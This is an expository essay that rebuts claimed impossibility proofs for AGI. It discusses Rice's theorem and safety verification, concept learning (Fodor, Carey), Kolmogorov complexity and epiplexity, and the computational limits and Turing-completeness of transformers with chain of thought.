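Rice's theorem is better suited to questions about verification. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a single method could determine, for every possible AGI, whether it will behave safely on all inputs. If safety depends on what the system computes, Rice's theorem rules out such a method. He does not conclude that safe systems are impossible. He accepts that one can check a fixed, finite system by going through all its possible behaviours, although this may take far too long. He compares this to chess, where perfect play is computable because there are finitely many positions, but no one could search all of the roughly 10⁴⁴.

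He then considers systems that rewrite their own code. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its successor will have the same safety status. He again notes that such systems are not necessarily unsafe.

But he also claims that one can certify a system's continuing safety only if the function it computes eventually stops changing. This repeats Schlereth's mistake. A program could return its input n, then rewrite itself to return n + 2, then n + 4, and so on. The function it computes would never stop changing, yet simple algebra proves that no version would ever return less than its input. The proof holds even if the same rewriting rule would ruin other programs, as his theorem requires. The lack of a general test does not rule out proofs about particular systems,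 and engineers can try to build systems for which such proofs exist.

*The Relativity of AGI* uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no computable certifier can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. This reasoning needs more care, because the paper defines AGI for agents with limited time and memory. The proof of Rice's theorem relies on a program that runs another program, M, for as long as M takes, perhaps forever, so it could exceed any fixed limit on time or memory.

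A certifier could run an agent until its budget ran out. If the tasks form a list and each has a known probability, a finite number of them make up at least 99.9% of the total probability. By testing the agent on those, a certifier could in principle determine its success rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. The testing might take longer than anyone could wait, but it would eventually finish, so undecidability is not the obstacle. Whether an agent succeeds can still be undecidable if the budget grows with the size of the task and the agent has to succeed on every task. For example, an agent could spend n steps on task n running some program M, and give a wrong answer only if M halts within that time. It would be right on every task exactly when M never halts.

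Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, come closer to comparing machines with people. They show that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, be trusted by people to be accurate, and reason at a human level all at once. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.

A small program illustrates the conflict by asking the AI whether the program itself will halt. The program runs forever if the AI answers "yes" and halts otherwise. Either answer would be false, because the program does the opposite of what the AI says. An accurate AI must therefore decline to answer, which makes the program halt. A person who trusts the AI to be accurate can work out that the program halts, even though the AI can't say so without being wrong.

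The person has the advantage because the program consults the AI. If it consulted the person instead, the AI could work out the answer but the person could not give it. The result also leaves open whether a system that is occasionally wrong, as people are, could reason at a human level. It limits what anyone can demand from an AI that must never make a false claim. This conclusion is more modest than Schlereth's and follows from the definitions.

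### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Schlereth's papers also appeal to Coq, a proof assistant renamed Rocq in 2025. A small core program checks every step, so an error in a long proof is very unlikely to get through. But the user can supply axioms, which Coq accepts without proof.

Someone could define a "frame", assume as an axiom that no program can leave its frame, define AGI as a program that leaves its frame, and prove in one line that AGI is impossible. That proof would pass Coq's proof checker, but so would a proof that AGI is possible, if the axiom were instead that some program can leave its frame. We would learn nothing about actual programs from either proof.

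*Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, has a section on axioms and hypotheses and also covers coqchk, a separate tool for rechecking compiled proofs. Coq's Print Assumptions command lists the axioms on which a theorem depends. A reader evaluating a formal proof of the Infinite Choice Barrier would start with that list, then compare the definitions of "policy", "frame" and "loss" with the systems they are supposed to describe.

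The definitions need particular attention because an assumption can also be part of a definition or of the theorem's conditions. If "algorithmic system" means a system that never changes its rules, then a proof that algorithmic systems never change their rules is correct but only restates the definition. Print Assumptions would list no axioms for that proof.

The policy that always answers 0 shows that the barrier theorem is false under the three assumptions Schlereth states. A consistent system cannot prove a false statement, so if his formalisation, PTAC v1.0, contains a Coq proof of the barrier, that proof must use a further assumption, define its terms differently, or prove a different theorem. Proving Rice's theorem in Coq would not be enough, since nobody disputes that theorem. Schlereth would also have to prove that the lack of a general test makes every policy fail.

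## Whether a finite set of symbols can yield new concepts

Schlereth presents semantic closure and frame innovation as corollaries of his theorem. The theorem fails as stated, but the corollaries could still be true for other reasons, and Schlereth offers one. He argues that because an algorithm works with a finite symbol set Σ, it can never reach a concept that needs a symbol outside Σ.

The question of whether a finite set of symbols can yield new concepts combines three questions: whether a system can express a new concept in the symbols it has, whether it can find the concept starting from its old frame, and whether it can recognise the concept as an improvement.

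### Writing a new frame in old symbols

A finite set of symbols can form infinitely many strings. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, and the letters in "electron" are much older than the discovery of electrons. A new concept can usually be expressed with a new combination of existing characters and rules for using it.

Take the child who has ten digits, a plus sign and an equals sign, and cannot write 5 − 27. The child could use the pair (5, 27) to stand for that number. (The brackets are only for the reader, since one number could go under the other.) Two pairs (a, b) and (c, d) stand for the same number when

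a + d = b + c,

which the child can check with ordinary addition. So (5, 27) is the same number as (0, 22), because 5 + 22 = 27 + 0. To add two pairs, the child adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. Mathematicians use this construction to define the negative numbers, and it needs no minus sign.

Turing showed in 1936 that something similar works for every frame whose rules a program can follow. A universal machine reads a coded description of another machine and then does what that machine would do. Given a description of (Σ′, R′), with each new symbol coded as a string of old ones, it carries out the rules R′ while its own rules stay the same. Every computer that displays a minus sign or a Chinese character does this with 0s and 1s. (Whether a transformer counts as a universal machine depends on how much memory and how many steps it gets.)

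The starting set can be very small. Combinatory logic, a system from the 1920s, has two basic symbols, K and S, with one rule each:

K x y = x

S x y z = x z (y z)

K picks the first of two inputs. The combination S K picks the second, because S K x y = K y (x y) = y. So K can serve as "true" and S K as "false", and b x y then means "if b, then x, otherwise y". Neither S nor K was defined in terms of truth or choice. *Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* points out that such systems build in essentially only the rules for combining functions, yet can carry out any computation.

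Schlereth defines AGI by performance, and a machine that follows R′ gives the answers that R′ gives, even if the coded frame means nothing to the machine.

### The formula for relative time

Schlereth's own example of an unreachable concept is relative time. In special relativity, the time τ that passes on a moving clock is

τ = ∫ √(1 − v²/c²) dt,

where v is the clock's speed, c is the speed of light and t is the time on clocks that stay at home. Physicists τ aside had used every sign in this formula long before 1905, and τ is only a Greek letter. At a steady speed of 0.6c, the square root is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so ten years at home are eight years for the traveller. Suppose that the older brother in Schlereth's story about the young Einstein is two years older, and that he spends those ten years flying out and back at 0.6c. When he lands, the brothers are the same age.

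A physicist of the 1890s could have worked out this integral and got 8, but he would have seen no importance in the number because his rules said that every clock shows t. The rule that a moving clock shows τ makes the formula part of relativity. Even a second time variable was already available. Hendrik Lorentz had introduced one in the 1890s as a mathematical aid called "local time", and Einstein wrote in 1907 that one only had to recognise this aid as time itself. The example is therefore a change in the rules R, and it required no new symbols.

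### Searching instead of deducing

Schlereth is right that nobody can deduce relativity from Newton's axioms. Those axioms imply that all good clocks agree, relativity implies that they sometimes disagree, and consistent axioms cannot imply both a statement and its negation. More computing power would therefore not help a system that only deduces.

But the axioms a program studies need not be the rules that run it. A program with fixed rules can write out one set of axioms after another, including sets that contradict each other, and compare their consequences with observations. Here is a very small version of such a search. The program looks for the rate of a moving clock, with speeds given as fractions of the speed of light, and tries short formulas first:

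| Formula | Rate at v = 0.6 | Rate at v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − v | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 − v² | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| √(1 − v²) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If measurements give rates of 0.8 and 0.6, only the last formula fits them. The example makes the job look much too easy, because someone has already given the program the hard part, the assumption that a clock's rate may depend on its speed. Also, nobody had such measurements in 1905. A search through whole systems of axioms would also eventually reach that assumption, but it might take absurdly long.

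An alphabet of 30 characters allows about 3.5 × 10²⁹ texts of 20 characters. A computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about 11,000 years, and for texts of 40 characters about 4 × 10³³ years. Schlereth is therefore right that random jumps are nearly useless in a large space if the search is blind. But his argument is about search time, which depends on how one searches. If the 20-character text consists of four familiar parts from a library of 1,000, there are only 10¹² combinations, which the same computer could test in a millionth of a second. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* describes a learner of this kind, which builds programs from simple functions such as "number of spots" and "add" and reuses fragments of them in later programs.

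Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, propose a way to measure how much of a concept a learner already has. Let T be the amount of information needed to specify the concept, and R the amount that the learner must take from its surroundings to arrive at it. The learner possesses the concept to the degree

T − R.

They illustrate this with word processors. Someone who types *The Hobbit* on an ordinary keyboard supplies about 587,000 bits of information. If a second program has an unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters, the user supplies only their order, about 57 bits. Both programs could express the book from the start, but the second needs far less information from the user to produce it.

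Prior knowledge can also hinder learning. Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people's bias towards Newtonian time may make R greater than T for relativity, so that learning the theory takes more information than writing it down. The same could happen to a program whose library came from Newtonian textbooks. The finite alphabet does not settle how far real systems can get with such a search, so that has to be tested by experiment.

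### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Jerry Fodor made a more careful version of the closure claim, arguing from 1975 onwards that learning cannot give anyone a fundamentally new concept. Suppose an experimenter shows a child some cards, says which of them are "daxes", and lets the child work out that a dax is anything green or triangular. Fodor thought that all learning had to work like this, by forming hypotheses and testing them. To test this hypothesis, the child must already be able to think "green or triangular", so the child has learned a fact about daxes using concepts they already had.

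A concept that is not made up of simpler ones is an even harder case, because a hypothesis about it would have to contain that concept. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, Fodor therefore denied that anyone can learn a language more expressive than one they already know.

In 1981 Jerry Fodor argued that hardly any everyday concepts have definitions in simpler terms, which would make most of them innate, even the concept of a carburettor. He admitted he was not convinced himself. In 2008 he argued that people cannot learn composite concepts either, though he allowed that they might acquire concepts through some brute process in the brain that does not count as learning.

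Fodor's argument is about people, so it is of limited use to Schlereth. If it is sound, Einstein did not learn the concept of relative time either, and a machine that starts with a suitable stock of concepts is at no disadvantage compared with him.

In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects two of Fodor's premises. The first is that all learning is hypothesis testing. An animal that falls ill after eating a new food learns to avoid that food without choosing between hypotheses. The second is that learners can build new concepts only by combining old ones logically. Her main alternative is "Quinean bootstrapping", named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds with little meaning. They connect the first few words with small sets of objects, notice that the next word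 goes with one more object, and extend this to the rest of the list. On Carey's account, they end up with number concepts they could not have defined beforehand.

The philosopher Georges Rey replied that the children could express those numbers all along, and that bootstrapping only made the concepts available for use. Carey calls this notion of having a concept "unproblematic, but empty". It implies that everyone is born with every concept they will ever use, which even a firm opponent of innate ideas could accept.

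Rule and Piantadosi partly agree with Rey. They argue that the human mind is probably universal in Turing's sense, so it can already express anything computable in principle and learning cannot add to that. In an earlier paper, Piantadosi proposed combinatory logic as a common low-level code for human mental representations. A concept built from the combinators S and K has internal structure even if no simpler concepts define it, just as a letter on a screen consists of bits rather than smaller letters.

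Actual minds have limited memory, though, so learning does extend what they can express. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can hold only five symbols at once. It can't form a thought that needs six. But if it names each of two groups of three symbols, it can combine the two names to form the six-symbol thought.

Deigan (2022), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, finds a different gap in Fodor's argument. Fodor assumes that anyone who does something has the ability to do it, which is false of things people do by luck. A learner that generates hypotheses at random may produce one that it could not have produced at will. If the hypothesis passes the test and the learner keeps it, the learner has used hypothesis testing to acquire a concept it did not already have.

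*fodor on concepts* (2013) argues in Fodor's defense that a theory of inductive learning explains how a learner moves around in a space of hypotheses, and takes the space itself for granted. None of the replies above answers this point, because every learner, human or machine, needs some starting equipment that it has not learned. But if that equipment is universal, it can be as small as S and K, and it excludes no concept that a program can represent. In 1950, Turing considered the paradox of how a machine with fixed rules could learn. He answered that the rules which change during learning are less basic and only temporarily valid.

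A follower of Fodor could also object that a structure of S's and K's is not yet a concept of anything. In Fodor's theory, DOG means dogs because dogs cause people to think DOG. The objection raises a serious question about meaning, but it gives no reason to think a finite alphabet is the obstacle, because dogs could also affect a program through a camera.

### Chaitin's theorem and better descriptions

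Schlereth's claim that a program could not recognise a good new idea depends on Chaitin's theorem. By this theorem, each consistent formal system with computable rules has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has Kolmogorov complexity greater than L.

To see why, suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits. A program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it finds one with this conclusion, and print the string. The program needs a proof checker, which might take 10,000 bits, and the number one million, which takes 20. So about 10,020 bits are enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which means the proof's conclusion is false.

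The theorem rules out proofs that no shorter description exists. It does not prevent anyone from finding a shorter description and checking it, which only requires running the program and comparing its output with the string. In 1885, for example, the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that one formula gives the wavelengths of four lines in the light of hydrogen:

λ = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

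It gives 656.1, 486.0, 433.9 and 410.1 nanometres, all within a tenth of a percent of the measured values. A program can check this as easily as a person can. Neither can prove in general that a description is the shortest possible, but scientists have never needed such proofs. A program that looks for improvements must limit the time it spends on each candidate, because some candidates run forever, so it may miss an improvement that runs slowly.

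Chaitin's theorem also limits what Schlereth can prove about his other use of complexity, the claim (made as ICBTheory) that many problems of social meaning are "formally incompressible". To prove this of a particular problem, he would have to prove that its description has a high Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem rules out any proof that a description's complexity exceeds a limit, L. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that L is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. That is a few hundred characters of text, so Schlereth could not give the proof he needs for any longer description.

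He could argue from probability instead. A record of coin tosses is almost certainly incompressible because of how tosses are produced. But he would then have to show that social meaning is produced in a similar way, and children learn it from a limited number of examples, which suggests that it has patterns.

Incompressible questions can also have easy answers. Someone could choose a million pairs of numbers at random and ask for their sums. No one can compress the list of pairs much, but a child who has learned addition can answer every question on it. Learning depends on a pattern that connects questions with answers, so the questions themselves can be random. For the occasional case with no pattern, the commenter pama suggested under ICBTheory's post that a machine could memorise the human solution.

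Schlereth also claims that in heavy-tailed domains "Kolmogorov complexity becomes infinite". This is false for any finite string, because a program can contain the string and print it. The complexity of an n-bit string is therefore at most n bits plus a small overhead, so a record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of at most slightly more than a million bits. An endless random sequence has no finite program, but no person or machine ever receives one.

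### When the data change with the frame

A new frame can be an improvement because it describes the same data more briefly, but *No Fixed Frame Is Enough* argues that the most important changes of frame alter what counts as data. Darwin worked with the same fossils as his predecessors, but after him different things about the fossils counted as features. A method that compares theories by how well they compress a fixed set of observations cannot evaluate a change in that set. Nova Spivack adds that a good new frame often makes the description longer at first. Copernicus's system was no simpler than Ptolemy's when he published it.

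The usual measure behind such comparisons is the minimum description length. It adds the length of a theory H to the length of the data x once the theory has helped to encode them:

length(H) + log₂(1/P(x | H)).

Suppose an old theory takes 100 bits to state and leaves 10 bits of unexplained detail in each observation, while a new one takes 1,000 bits and leaves 1 bit. After 50 observations, the old theory has the shorter total description, at 600 bits against 1,050. The totals are equal at 100 observations, and after 200 the new theory's is shorter, at 1,200 bits against 2,100. A program that always dropped the theory with the longer description would discard the new theory too early. A program can avoid this by keeping several theories at once, as a mixture of predictors does, but this takes more computing time.

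Spivack's point about the data is harder to answer. One could require every theory to account for the same raw record, such as photographs of the fossils, and count the rules for picking out features as part of the theory. This works as long as the record contains what the new theory needs. Darwin did not label most of his Galápagos finches by island, because he did not yet see that it mattered, and compression could not have recovered the labels from the birds alone. He had to turn to collections that other people on the voyage had labelled. A system can avoid this limitation if it can collect new observations rather than only reanalyse an archive. The choice of programming language matters less, since switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, though for small datasets that constant may be large enough to change which theory is preferred.

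### New structure from computation alone

Information theory seems to offer one more argument for closure. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. The output can contain hardly more information than the input and the program together. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing when it taught itself chess. The rules of the game and the learning method are both short, yet the trained system plays better than any person and its weights fill megabytes.

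Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by asking what an observer with limited computing power can learn. The shortest description of AlphaZero's weights is roughly "run the training program", which is useless to anyone who cannot afford to run it. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

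Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the expected number of bits that remain unpredictable. They call the length of the best program the data's "epiplexity", meaning the amount of structure this observer can extract.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress, because the result was effectively random to them. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly and learned a lot of structure. The three rules are equally short and use the same two symbols.

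Rule 54 is defined only in terms of a cell and its neighbours, yet it produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. An observer with enough computing power can ignore these patterns and apply the rule 48 times, but one with less has to find shortcuts, such as recognising the patterns and learning what happens when they meet. In another experiment, models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing power increased. Above a certain level, a model that worked through the steps one by one did better, and the measured structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably found the short rule. If they are right, limited resources can make a learner need concepts that occur nowhere in the program that produced its data.

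When Finzi and colleagues hid some cells of the first row under rule 30, however, the models could still infer the hidden cells, but the computing power required grew exponentially with their number. That is consistent with trying every possible combination, of which there are about a million for 20 cells.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner takes in, but Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to any particular task. In one of their experiments, a model that saw the final position of a chess game before the moves had to absorb more structure than one that saw the moves first. The extra structure later made it clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

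## What transformers can and cannot compute

A machine that can carry out any computation can follow any frame's rules that a program can follow. Whether a transformer is such a machine depends on how many steps it may take and how much it can store. Schlereth claims limits on all algorithms, whereas several of the limits below come from the transformer's design.

### One pass through the network

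A transformer produces each token with a forward pass, which sends the text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time. For each position, it computes a weighted average of information from other positions, a step called attention, and then does some arithmetic on the result. A text of a million tokens takes far more computation than a text of ten, but it goes through the same number of layers.

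In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied the computational limits of this design by comparing transformers with circuits. The circuits are built from threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n and the longest path through the circuit stays the same length for every n.

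Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the numbers inside the network have a length in bits proportional to log n. About 20 bits can point to any position in a text of a million tokens, but they can't store the text. The proof then goes roughly like this:

1. An operation on c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can contain the complete table of answers and look one up in a few steps.
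2. Attention has to add up n numbers, and threshold gates can do this at constant depth.
3. The number of layers is fixed, so joining the circuits for all the layers still gives a circuit of constant depth.

A single forward pass therefore solves only problems in TC⁰.

Finding a ball hidden under one of five cups after a long list of swaps seems to require more than TC⁰. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that following rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹. A TC⁰ circuit family can handle lists of every length only if the two classes are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. Merrill and Sabharwal also name harder tasks, such as solving systems of linear equations.

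Nobody has proved that these tasks lie outside TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is still unknown even whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of problems solvable in a polynomial number of steps. If precision stays constant as the text grows, a stricter limit holds without relying on a conjecture. A single pass then can't determine, for strings of every length, whether there are more 1s than 0s. Both limits concern sufficiently long inputs, so a deep network may still follow a dozen swaps correctly. A person given one second to name the right cup, however long the list of swaps, would also fail once the list was long enough.

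### Written steps as memory

The game becomes easy if the model can write down the ball's position after each swap, because each new token then depends only on the previous position and one swap. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought.

The same idea works for any Turing machine, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape and moves left or right according to fixed rules. A transformer has no tape and can't erase what it has written. Instead, each token can record one step of the machine, giving its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Suppose a machine started at cell 1 and the text so far records these steps:

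| Step | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | right |
| 2 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 1 | left |
| 4 | 0 | left |

To produce the next token, the network has to determine which symbol the machine is now reading. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it can do this. The network adds up the machine's moves. Two to the right and two to the left put the machine back at cell 1. The network then finds the last time the machine was at that cell, step 1, and retrieves the symbol from that step, X. The machine's rules then determine the next step.

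Attention computes averages, not sums, which makes the second operation awkward. A machine two cells to the right of its start has an average move of 2/4 after four steps but 2/10 after ten. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) solve this by pairing each average with one divided by the number of steps. The pairs (2/4, 1/4) and (2/10, 1/10) both have the ratio 2 to 1, so scaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can match them.

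Let TIME(t) be the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) the problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens first. Leaving out logarithmic factors, Merrill and Sabharwal prove that

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If t grows only like log n, the extra tokens add little. If t grows in proportion to n, the transformer can follow the cups. If t can be any fixed power of n, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that ignores everything except the best matches, a slightly modified normalisation step, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, show that constant precision is enough if the vectors inside the network grow slightly.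 With T written tokens, such a transformer can then simulate any circuit of T gates, for any polynomial T.

### Turing-completeness and its conditions

A system is Turing-complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez and colleagues, 2019) gave an early proof for transformers that compute with exact fractions of any length. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the precision and the number of parameters fixed, and lets only the context window, the stretch of text the network can read at once, grow with the memory a task needs. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) replaces idealised attention with softmax, the rule that real models use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*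 (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) points out that Jiang's construction is exponentially slower than the machine it simulates. Its own construction avoids this slowdown and works at low precision, but needs a slightly larger network for longer computations.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that most proofs that transformers are Turing-complete describe a family of networks, with a larger network for each longer task. A deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed precision, so what it can compute depends on what happens when the window is full. If the system replaces old text with a short summary, they show that it has constant memory and can't recognize palindromes of every length. If it drops the first token each time it adds one at the end, its memory is proportional to the length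 of the input. If it can add two tokens while dropping one, its text can grow without limit, and the system can be Turing-complete.

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, tested this last arrangement on an existing model, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. They first showed that 2,027 rules for replacing symbols are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. Without changing the model's weights, they then wrote one prompt that made it apply every rule correctly. Because the model always chose its most likely token, it gave the same output each time for a given rule, so checking the 2,027 cases once was enough to cover runs of any length.

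In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, however much text it generates, partly because its codes for positions in the text begin to repeat. But they also prove that an agent, defined as transformers in a loop with a memory and simple tools for editing it, is Turing-complete and so avoids this limit.

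| Work | Numerical precision | What grows with longer tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Exact fractions | Window and precision | Turing-complete |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Logarithmic | Window and precision | Exactly P, with polynomially many tokens |
| Li and Wang | Fixed | Window | Turing-complete |
| Jiang and colleagues | Unlimited | Window and precision | Turing-complete |
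| Brösamle and Eckstein | Almost fixed | Window and network size | Any Turing machine, up to a chosen limit |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Fixed | Text outside the window | Turing-complete |
| Qiao and colleagues | Fixed | External memory | Turing-complete |

No physical device has unlimited memory, so laptops and people with a finite supply of paper aren't strictly Turing-complete either. Constant memory can also be very large. A window of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible contents.

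### Models that always stop

Logrus Global's *Why no AGI can be built with language models*, a set of notes on a May 2024 talk by the computer scientist Ryan Cotterell, gives a shorter impossibility argument. It defines a language model as a probability distribution over finite texts, so such a model stops with probability one. But a Turing-complete system must be able to run forever. The notes conclude that no language model is Turing-complete, and therefore that none is a general-purpose reasoner.

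Given the definition, the first conclusion is right, because some programs never stop and a system that always stops can't reproduce them. Jiang and colleagues therefore include endless chains of thought in their proof.

The second conclusion doesn't follow. A computable function that gives an output for every input has, by definition, a program that always stops. Examples include adding whole numbers, choosing a legal chess move and giving some reply to a question. For these tasks, the ability to run forever only adds runs that never produce an answer.

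However, no single program that always stops can run every other program that always stops. The proof resembles the one about halting. If such a program existed, a second program could use it to run any always-stopping program on that program's own text and add 1 to the result. Given its own text, the second program would have to return a number one larger than the number it returns, which is impossible. A system that always stops must therefore cut some computations short. This matters very little in practice, because a limit of 10^200 steps would not interrupt anything that a real computer could finish.

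A model that stops with probability one can still have no maximum output length. For example, a model that stops with probability 1/1,000 after each token writes 1,000 tokens on average, but its output can be any length. The argument also applies to only one text at a time, and an agent can call the model again.

### What training finds

All these proofs concern expressivity. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. One example is parity, the task of saying whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, note that transformers can express parity but have long had difficulty learning it. They explain this with C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. If a C-RASP program can do a task, their theory predicts that a transformer trained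 on short examples will also handle longer ones. No C-RASP program computes parity directly, but Jiang and colleagues give one that computes it with a chain of thought.

In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that no program can work out in general how long training examples must be for a transformer to generalize to longer inputs, even if the transformer has only two layers. Their proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose letter counts solve it. If the equation has no solution, the program accepts nothing. A learner can't tell whether a solution exists until the examples are long enough to contain the smallest one, which may be enormous. For x² = 61y² + 1, the smallest solution with positive y has x = 1,766,319,049. No computable function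 of an equation's size bounds its smallest solution, because such a bound would let a program decide which equations have solutions, and Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no program can.

Yang and colleagues assume a perfect learner that sees every string up to some length, so better training methods would not help. A person who saw the same strings would face the same difficulty. For any program size, some finite length is enough, but the learner has no general way to know when it has reached that length.

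Results are better with fixed precision, where Yang and colleagues show that examples of exponential length are enough, and sometimes necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad a target for such bounds. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the exponential length to a polynomial one by measuring strings in compressed form, so that "ab" repeated a thousand times counts as short.

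Training can teach a transformer to carry out a long procedure. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by guessing and backtracking. Six-layer models learned this well if they summarised their progress after every 512 tokens. Without summaries, models of the same size did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each. But these models had step-by-step records to copy, so the experiment doesn't show that training can teach a transformer to invent such a procedure.

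Qiao and colleagues also prove that, for a large class of tasks that includes arithmetic, training has zero probability of producing a transformer that is correct on inputs of every length. The proof assumes that the model has only a limited number of ways to write out its working, and that its weights are real numbers with unlimited precision. A real model's weights have finitely many possible values, so a given setting of them can have a positive probability. Requiring correctness at every length is also extreme, since nobody expects a person to add numbers of every length without ever making a mistake.

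### What frozen weights fix

Spivack counts a deployed model as one more fixed standpoint because its weights don't change. But a universal machine's rules don't change either, and it can still follow any program in its input. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a fixed transformer that can evaluate any TC⁰ circuit described in its prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues did something similar by prompting a commercial model that wasn't designed for the purpose.

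Text in the context window can give a model new rules to follow, but the weights still determine how well it follows them, and the rules are gone when the conversation ends. External memory keeps the rules for later and can make the whole system Turing-complete, but it doesn't make each step reliable. Qiao and colleagues tested GLM4.5-air on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations each. The model got 73% right on its own and 83% as an agent with a memory. Many of the agent's remaining errors were mistakes in a single operation or in the order of operations.

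Further training changes the weights, so the model can use what it has learned without rereading it. Hassabis lists this kind of continual learning as missing. But even a model that trained after every conversation would have the same number of layers, so each pass would stay within TC⁰. It would also follow a training rule that someone chose in advance.

### Computing costs and meaning

The TC⁰ limit comes from having a fixed number of layers, and other designs avoid it. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, can follow the five cups without writing anything down. Another limit comes from attention, because an average dilutes its parts. For a transformer with L layers, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token before the last in a text of length n changes the final output by at most

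C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C depends on the network. In a long enough text, a single minus sign therefore has almost no effect on the next token, although it may change the answer completely. This too depends on the design. Jiang and colleagues multiply the attention scores by log n, which lets the network keep its focus on a few tokens in a long text. The limits on always-stopping programs and on learning from short examples are not specific to transformers at all.

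These theorems classify problems by the time, memory or examples they require, regardless of what, if anything, the symbols mean. Using a new frame can take little computation. For a clock moving at a steady speed, the formula for relative time needs only a few multiplications, a division and a square root, all of which constant-depth threshold circuits can do. Following the cups needs no new concept, but it probably can't be done in a single pass. Discovering the formula might take a long search, but a transformer that can write down its steps is not limited to one pass.

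## Whether heavy tails defeat learning

Schlereth's third barrier, statistical breakdown, concerns the data rather than the machine. He claims that where outcomes follow p(x) ∼ x^(−α) with α ≤ 1, the mean and variance are infinite, entropy is undefined, and learning cannot converge. In the second part of his trilogy, he calls probabilistic inference in such domains "structurally unstable".

### Which exponent α is

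The formula p(x) ∼ x^(−α) looks like a probability density, which gives the chance per unit of x. But with α ≤ 1 and no upper limit on x, it can't be one. The total area under a density has to be 1, and for α = 1 the area from 1 to M is

∫₁^M (1/x) dx = ln M,

which grows without limit as M does. Smaller values of α make the area larger still, and multiplying by a constant doesn't help.

The formula does work if x has a largest value, but then the mean, variance and entropy are all finite. For example, language models learn from text, and in a long English text the share of the nth most common word is roughly proportional to 1/n, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed the law exactly, a word picked at random from the text would have an entropy of about 11.5 bits, against 16.6 bits if all the words were equally common.

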